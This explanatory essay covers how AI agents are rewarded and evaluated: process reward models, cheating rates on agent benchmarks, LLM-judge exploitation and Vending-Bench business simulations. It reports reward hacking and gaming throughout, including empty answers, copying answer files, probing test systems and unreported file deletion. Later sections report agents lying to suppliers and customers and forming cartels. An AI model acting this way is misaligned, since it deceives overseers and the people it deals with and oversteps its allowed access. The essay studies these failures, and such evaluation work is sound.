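Using the minimum step score as the reward has a drawback for agents, which often work by trial and error. An agent that edits the wrong file, sees a test fail and undoes the edit gets the same minimum as one that leaves the mistake in place. Each extra step also adds a chance of a low score. If each step has an independent 5% chance of scoring badly, a 20-step run avoids all bad scores only 36% of the time, compared with 95% for a one-step run. Training on the minimum therefore encourages a model to take fewer steps.

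### Thinking without solving

Cheng and colleagues tested both methods by training three Qwen models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on about 8,000 maths problems, with eight answers per problem. Some runs used only the step scores, some used only a check of the final answer, and others used step scores for every problem and an answer check for a tenth of them.

With summed scores, training collapsed by step 25, with or without the answer checks. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score on five maths benchmarks fell from 39.5% before training to about 30% by step 80.

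One training example shows how this happened. The model had to rotate a complex number around a point. It wrote three preparatory steps and then six solution steps, with the first mistake in step 5. With the sum, the preparatory steps got credits of 2.54, 1.57 and 0.82, and every solution step got a negative credit, including step 4, which was correct and had a score of 0.90. Training on examples like this taught the model to think about problems without solving them. With the minimum, all nine steps got small negative credits, and step 5 got the largest, −0.32.

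The table gives average scores on the five benchmarks. Both rows with step scores use the minimum.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Answer checks only | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Step scores only | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Step scores, plus answer checks on 10% of problems | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

This is a success for step rewards, since training with them matched the accuracy of training with answer checks in about 30% as many training steps. That comparison leaves out the work of labelling reasoning steps and training the process reward model. The combined reward's average of 53.3 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B is less impressive than it looks, because most of its lead comes from AMC23, a test of 40 problems, where it got 82.5% and the other two rewards got 60%. Without AMC23, it averages 46.0 and the others average 45.3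 and 45.4. On the other two models, the combined reward still leads by about 2.5 points without that test.

The scores also come from the best checkpoint that Cheng and colleagues saved in each run, so they don't show what happened later. With the minimum and no answer checks, the 7-billion-parameter maths model's accuracy fell sharply at training step 270 while its reward went up. It had learned to answer problems with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday", or with nothing. The process reward model scores each step using only the text up to that point, so its score for "Thank you." couldn't take into account that no solution followed. Cheng and colleagues saw this in every experiment that relied on step scores alone. In another version, which compared each step with the average step in other answers, the model learned to put everything into one very long step, so the process reward model had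 no separate steps to score.

The answer checks on a tenth of the problems were enough to prevent empty answers, but training could still collapse. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores for Qwen2.5-7B, training went normally until training step 361, when some long and very repetitive answers began to end in the right result. The answer checker marked them correct, and by step 365 training had collapsed. Treating repetitive answers as wrong helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed. LongWriter-Zero had much the same problem with disguised repetition.

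These experiments show that the rule for combining step scores can decide whether training works at all. But they used maths problems, which are far shorter than a day's work by an agent and can't settle whether taking the minimum score suits tasks with many recoverable mistakes.

### What a checkable end state adds

Many agent tasks, unlike stories, have an end state that a program can check. In Cheng and colleagues' longer runs on the two maths models, the model wrote about 256,000 answers. Checking a tenth of them, about 25,600, takes very little computation. Doing the same for stories would require readers to judge 25,600 of them, and two readers might disagree about any one. Agent developers can therefore use step rewards to speed up learning and check the end state to detect a policy that has stopped doing the task, a safeguard that the story rewards lacked.

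Checking the end state can still miss what matters. In the hotel example, a test that counts invoices for cancelled guests passes after the agent has deleted the bookings. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* points out that a check on the final answer also ignores how the model reached it, so it can reward lucky guesses and invented reasoning. A story reward that detects an event but ignores what led up to it has the same flaw.

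An agent with access to files can also rewrite the tests, change the logs or look up the answers. A story model rewarded for writing discoveries can fill its story with "Mara finds", but it can't edit the program that counts them. The reliability of an agent's reward therefore depends on the security of the computer the agent runs on, as well as on what the check measures.

### How often agents cheat

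Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Each figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the results for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

| | Runs with cheating |
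|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In a scenario similar to the deleted bookings, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

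The differences between the best models are uncertain, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be noise, so current training doesn't inevitably produce frequent cheating. Even low rates add up over long projects. In a project of 20 independent tasks, an agent that cheats in 4.1% of tasks has a 57% chance of cheating at least once, and an agent that cheats in 0.8% has a 15% chance.

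Models can cheat much more often when a task is hard and a shortcut is available. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity challenges that required finding a hidden string of text. The models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the challenge without cheating only 26.1% of the time. Some searched the web for published solutions, which NIST, the US standards agency, calls solution contamination. Others read the answer from the test system's files.

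Kouremetis then told the models not to cheat. With the sternest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned of automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more under the instructions, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches to probing the test system. Baldo and colleagues saw a similar shift after retraining their counselling reward model.

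Asking the model afterwards is not a reliable check either. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that every model in its cybersecurity tests sometimes tried to cheat. When asked, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often didn't mention it. One task was impossible because of a configuration error, and the model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to break into AISI's test system. AISI found no clear relationship between how able a model was and how often it cheated, and suspects that training methods matter more.

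All these studies need a way to detect cheating, and human reviewers and LLM judges both miss cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in coding tasks so that a program can record when an agent takes one. This is the same idea as planting plot holes in stories and has the same limit, because the program can detect only planted shortcuts.

Agents that work in teams may cheat far more than their individual rates suggest. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see a shared record of one another's work. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated, although such agents rarely cheated when working alone. When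 an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. The calculation for 20 independent tasks is therefore probably too optimistic for a team, because one accepted shortcut makes the next more likely.

### When the check is another model

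Some agent tasks, such as reviewing a contract, have no end state that a program can fully check, so developers use an LLM judge. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running such systems in production, mostly to review legal and commercial documents. In each system, one model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions and keeps the versions that score best. This is not reinforcement learning, because the model's weights never change, but it similarly optimizes the instructions for a high score.

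In one set of 47 contract cases, an agent got a perfect score by opening files left over from earlier tests and copying the expected answers. Without access to files, it passed 68.1% of the cases.

Other failures required no access to anything. A judge in a compliance system compared each agent's explanation with a reference explanation and favoured explanations that used certain key terms. The optimising model exploited this by instructing the agent to begin every explanation with a standard passage full of those terms. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no better at finding problems in contracts. Heilig's nonsense prose got high marks in a similar way.

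Mistakes in the data did lasting damage too. A software fault had labelled a contract without its required tax clauses as acceptable. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge marked this as an error, and the optimising model then removed the tax rules from the agent's instructions. In an ordinary test, the wrong label would only have lowered the agent's score by one mark, but here it made the agent worse at every later contract with the same defect.

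Wahi also tried to improve a judge that rated the quality of code from 1 to 5. Four rewrites of its scoring instructions did not make it match the reference ratings exactly any more often. Making it write its reasons before the score raised exact agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, which Wahi presents as the only change that worked. But with 54 collections of code, this is a rise from 23 matches to 28, and the judge had already matched 25 with its original instructions. A model had also produced 39 of the 54 reference ratings. The result is weak evidence that writing reasons first improves judges in general, particularly since a similar change made Fein and colleagues' story judge less accurate.

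An advantage of rewriting instructions over training a model's weights is that people can read the result. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) compared the two methods on three tasks with deliberately flawed rewards. In one task, a model had to build a chain of words in which each neighbouring pair belongs to a common phrase, then list possible faults in its answer. An LLM judge read both parts, so admitting a fault could lower the score, and Biddulph and Carroll expected the model to learn to stop admitting faults. Across the three tasks, optimised instructions that led to frequent cheating often described the trick openly, while models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned theirs less consistently in their reasoning. Deleting the offending passages from the instructions reduced the cheating and raised the true reward. The tricks were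 simple and needed no reasoning to carry out, so this comparison favours written instructions more than a harder task might.

Wahi's remedy is to keep the judge but let ordinary programs overrule it. Before the judge sees a proposed change, a program limits its size, searches it for instructions to read files, and checks that the agent's output will still have the right format. If the change passes and the judge approves it, the program reruns the tests and reverses the change if the pass rate has dropped. Over about fifty rounds, these checks rejected or reversed 13 changes, including one that had cut a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%.

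Wahi also puts an impossible case in each set of tests, an idea that came from a mistake in one contract case. That case required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, so no honest agent could pass it. The agents with perfect scores had passed it, which showed that they had copied the answers. An impossible case can reveal copying even when nobody knows how the agent got the answers. It would not have caught the agent that padded its explanations, because that agent never saw the answers.

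The best evidence that the protected system improves agents comes from its largest set of tests, with 100 cases. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for optimisation and by 10.5 points on the 19 that the optimising model never saw. A real improvement should produce similar gains on both, but the gain on the unseen cases amounts to only two more passes.

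## Scoring a long-running agent by the money it makes

Developers can also score an agent by giving it a business to run and counting the money at the end, ignoring its individual steps. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) does this with a simulated vending machine to measure long-term coherence, meaning whether an agent keeps performing well over a very long task.

The business is deliberately simple. Ordering drinks, filling a machine and setting prices are each easy for a language model, so if an agent fails after a hundred days, the likely cause is the length of the task and not the difficulty of any one part. AI Engineer (2026), summarising a talk by Petersson, also gives a more practical reason, that running an entire business seemed too ambitious for a first test.

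### Running the machine

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate the machine. It looks up products on the web and orders them from wholesalers by email, and the orders arrive a few days later. A second agent does the physical jobs, such as stocking the machine and collecting the cash. Each action takes between five minutes and five hours of simulated time, and the agent can also skip to the next morning.

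GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies using information about the real companies. It also sets each product's typical price, normal daily sales and price elasticity, which is how strongly sales react to price. Suppose a drink normally sells 10 bottles a day at $2 and has an elasticity of −1.5. If the agent charges $2.40, 20% more, sales fall by 30% to 7 bottles. The program then adjusts for the weekday, season, weather and variety of products, and adds random variation.

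The model's input includes only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, so it can store information in a notepad and two databases. A run lasts 2,000 messages, which takes 5 to 10 hours and about 25 million tokens, but it ends early if the agent can't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth at the end, counting cash and the purchase price of unsold stock.

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. These are some of the results:

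| | Mean net worth | Lowest net worth | Mean units sold | Fewest units sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 0 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 0 |
| Human (one attempt) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 344 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 89 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 108 |

These scores are out of date, and Andon Labs lists this version of the benchmark as deprecated. The comparison with a human was always rough. One person played for five hours and got through 67 simulated days, while o3-mini's longest run covered 222 days, which gave it much more time to make sales.

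The differences between runs of the same model are more informative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made far more money than the human on average, but it sold nothing in at least one of its five runs.

### From a late delivery to the FBI

Most of the failures began when the agent tried to stock the machine before its order had arrived. It tried on the morning of the delivery date given in the supplier's email, and the goods came later that day. Checking again that evening would have solved the problem, but many agents never did.

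In Sonnet's shortest run, about 18 simulated days, the agent announced that it was closing the business. When it noticed that the $2 daily fee was still leaving its account, it emailed the FBI to report a financial crime. When the program reminded it to continue, it replied that the business was dead and only crimes were occurring. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent started describing its actions in plain text instead of calling the tools, and did nothing for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and threatened legal action, with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.

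A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up on the business and later began writing a story about its own situation. In the story, the agent listlessly checked its inbox, which led it to notice the date on a delivery email. It then restocked the machine and made some sales.

Sonnet's messages to the FBI are coherent in a narrow sense, because each follows from the one before. If the business really had closed, a continuing charge would be suspicious, and reporting it would be reasonable. But the sequence as a whole no longer relates to the task, much like a generated story that makes sense from sentence to sentence but has no overall direction.

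Net worth is a bad measure of this run because it can rank an agent that breaks down completely above one that keeps working but does poorly. None of Sonnet's runs finished below $476, so the agent that wrote to the FBI finished with more money than the average GPT-4o agent, which sold 258 products and ended with $335. An agent that stops trading loses only $2 a day, while one that keeps trading badly can lose more.

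### Whether a full memory explains the failures

Backlund and Petersson checked whether the models were failing because their input had become too long. Across nine models, the correlation between the average day the 30,000-token memory filled up and the average day sales stopped was only 0.167. They concluded that growing input could not be the whole explanation.

That correlation depends heavily on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25, although its memory didn't fill until day 111. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81, so the low overall figure is poor evidence against a link between full memory and the failures. The higher figure doesn't show that full memory caused them, however, because a model that uses fewer messages per simulated day will tend both to fill its memory and to stop selling on a later day.

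The timing is better evidence. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled, when its input was no longer growing. This counts against input length as the cause, but not against forgetting, since a full memory loses something old whenever something new arrives. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after their memory filled, five of them within about two weeks. Forgetting may have contributed, but it can't explain everything either, because GPT-4o mini did worse with a larger memory than with a smaller one, and checking the stockroom twice doesn't require a long memory.

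A later result suggests a larger role for memory. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 did much better when it was set to reason less. At the maximum setting, it used about five times as many reasoning tokens, so its history reached the length limit more often and was compacted (replaced with a shorter version) more than twice as often. Andon Labs suspects that fewer compactions let the agent remember things for longer. The agent's notes fit this explanation. It rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run and kept a dozen overlapping notes, including "biz_state" and "BUSINESS_STATE".

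### The newer scores

In Vending-Bench 2, the agent again starts with $500, but it runs the business for a full simulated year and the score is its bank balance at the end. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version adds real-world complications such as adversarial suppliers and delayed deliveries. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), posted on 24 September, gives these averages:

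| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Grok 4.7 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean final balance | $15,515 | $14,428 | $11,182 | $10,537 | $9,235 |

The best agents are also much steadier than those of early 2025. The leaderboard for Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lists a spread of ±$1,074 for GPT-6 Astra, or 7% of its average. If that figure is a standard error over five runs, the standard deviation is about 15% of the average. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's mean and worst run imply a standard deviation of at least 44% of its average. The two models were tested on different versions of the benchmark, so the comparison is inexact, but current agents evidently run a simple simulated business for a year without the breakdowns that used to be common.

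Small differences in rank mean little, however. Claude Opus 5 averages only $245 more than Claude Opus 4.7, and its spread is ±$2,094.

### What a balance measures besides coherence

A final balance is much harder to raise with a superficial feature than the story rewards were. A plot could meet Tambwekar and colleagues' goal with "They adored the party", but no single event makes a profit on its own when running a business. An order only helps if the agent then stocks the goods, sells them above cost and remembers to order more. To make money for a year, an agent has to do this hundreds of times, so a high balance is good evidence that it kept track of the business.

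A low balance is harder to interpret because money also depends on skill. Opus 4.7 negotiated prices about half those Opus 4.8 accepted. Suppose two agents each sell 10,000 drinks at $2, and one pays $0.60 per drink while the other pays $1.20. The first makes $14,000 and the second $8,000, even if they are equally well organised. In the original tests, GPT-4o mini sold more products than the human but priced them too low and made less money.

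Averages can also hide inconsistency. Gemini 1.5 Flash finished with an average of $572, a profit of $72, but only one of its five runs went well. The other four failed within a few days without a sale. An agent that made $72 in every run would have had the same average, and anyone choosing an agent for its coherence would much prefer it.

Even a good run can include bad management. In Sonnet's most profitable run, the agent kept ordering new products when the machine ran low instead of using those already in storage. This didn't lower the score because net worth counted unsold stock at full cost. Counting only the bank balance, as Vending-Bench 2 does, fixes this, but an agent that found one very profitable product early could still score well while managing everything else badly.

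*AutoVend* (2026), which introduces another vending benchmark, argues that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeded. It lists measures that other benchmarks have added to the final score, including progress during the run and estimates of how much each action gained or lost. Such estimates would distinguish good stock control from luck with one product, and could also show how much of the money came from lying.

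### How the money was made

All three models in Andon Labs' September tests deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 calculated false price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed to. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Grok 4.7 hid duplicate shipments from the suppliers who had sent them, and had written this down as a policy. Grok's dishonesty was a form of coherence, since the agent made a rule and followed it.

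An agent can make money by lying to a supplier. According to Claude World's summary of Andon Labs' findings, Claude Opus 4.6 told one supplier that it was a loyal customer who bought more than 500 units a month exclusively from them. It had also bought from competitors, but the claim won a 40% price cut. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* reports that the model set a record of $8,018 and that it told a customer it had processed a refund when it hadn't. Andon Labs' own account of Opus 4.8 confirms that earlier Claude models lied about refunds. In its review of the year, Opus 4.6 counted "refund avoidance" as a success worth hundreds of dollars, a small part of the $8,018. The lower supply costs probably mattered much more.

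In a separate test, Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run competing machines at the same location and can email one another. The Ukrainian news report *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes one game. The agents were buying drinks for $1.50, and GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others not to sell below $2.15. Once they had agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. The cut reduced its profit per bottle by 1.5%, and Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. When Opus matched the new price, Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty for Opus. Management answered every complaint by saying that it might or might not act, and it never did.

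Customers gained a cent per bottle from Sol's betrayal, so it was arguably less harmful than the agreement it broke. A profit score rewards whichever of the two makes more money, regardless of which does more harm.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* links Opus 5's balance of $11,182 to its broken agreements with rivals. That can't be right, because the figure is its average from the solo test, where it had no rivals. The Arena's instructions also encourage ruthlessness. They include a threat to shut down agents that make less money than the others, according to *Andon Labs*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about Claude Mythos Preview.

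### Bad conduct and low scores

We can't conclude that agents reach high scores because they behave badly. Andon Labs found no deception by Opus 4.8, which earned less than earlier models, but two problems unrelated to honesty could also have lowered its earnings. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and it often left its machine mostly empty.

Claude Fable 5 is a clearer counterexample. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the model lied to a supplier about a cheaper competing offer and planned to make a rival depend on it for stock. In five Arena games, it was the only agent to propose fixing prices, yet it finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. In the solo test, it earned less than Opus 4.7 at every reasoning setting. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12, though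 a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

So the balance is very weak evidence of good or bad conduct. Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 finished the September Arena games within $200 of each other, although Grok cheated far more often than Opus in Gray Swan's tests.

Andon Labs found the misconduct by reading what the agents wrote, and some of those passages make it harder to predict how the agents would behave outside a simulation. Fable 5 considered not paying a refund because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". An agent that reasons like this might treat real customers better. Good behaviour in the simulation may not continue outside it either. When Opus 4.8 declined to fix prices, it tended to mention the risk of punishment, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written about ethics and integrity. An agent that is honest because it expects to be penalised may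 be less honest where nobody is checking.

### Fifteen real businesses

Andon Labs has since tried the same kind of score with real money. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents think up their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports on the first results, published in December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece, and no human could help them. Each business had a bank account, a debit card, a website and a way to take payments.

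All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 per business, though it made no sales. It spent only $65 per business on advertising. The business Same Day Funeral Programs made two sales and lost $503, while Exhibit Volume made none and lost $18.

An agent that had spent nothing would have won. The same flaw let the agent that wrote to the FBI outscore GPT-4o, and testing with real customers and real money did not remove it. The short trial made it worse, since a new business usually has to pay for advertising before it can sell anything, and 77 hours leaves little time to earn the money back. Over a full year, an agent that did nothing would probably lose to any competent one, but the ranking after three days mostly reflects which agent spent the least.
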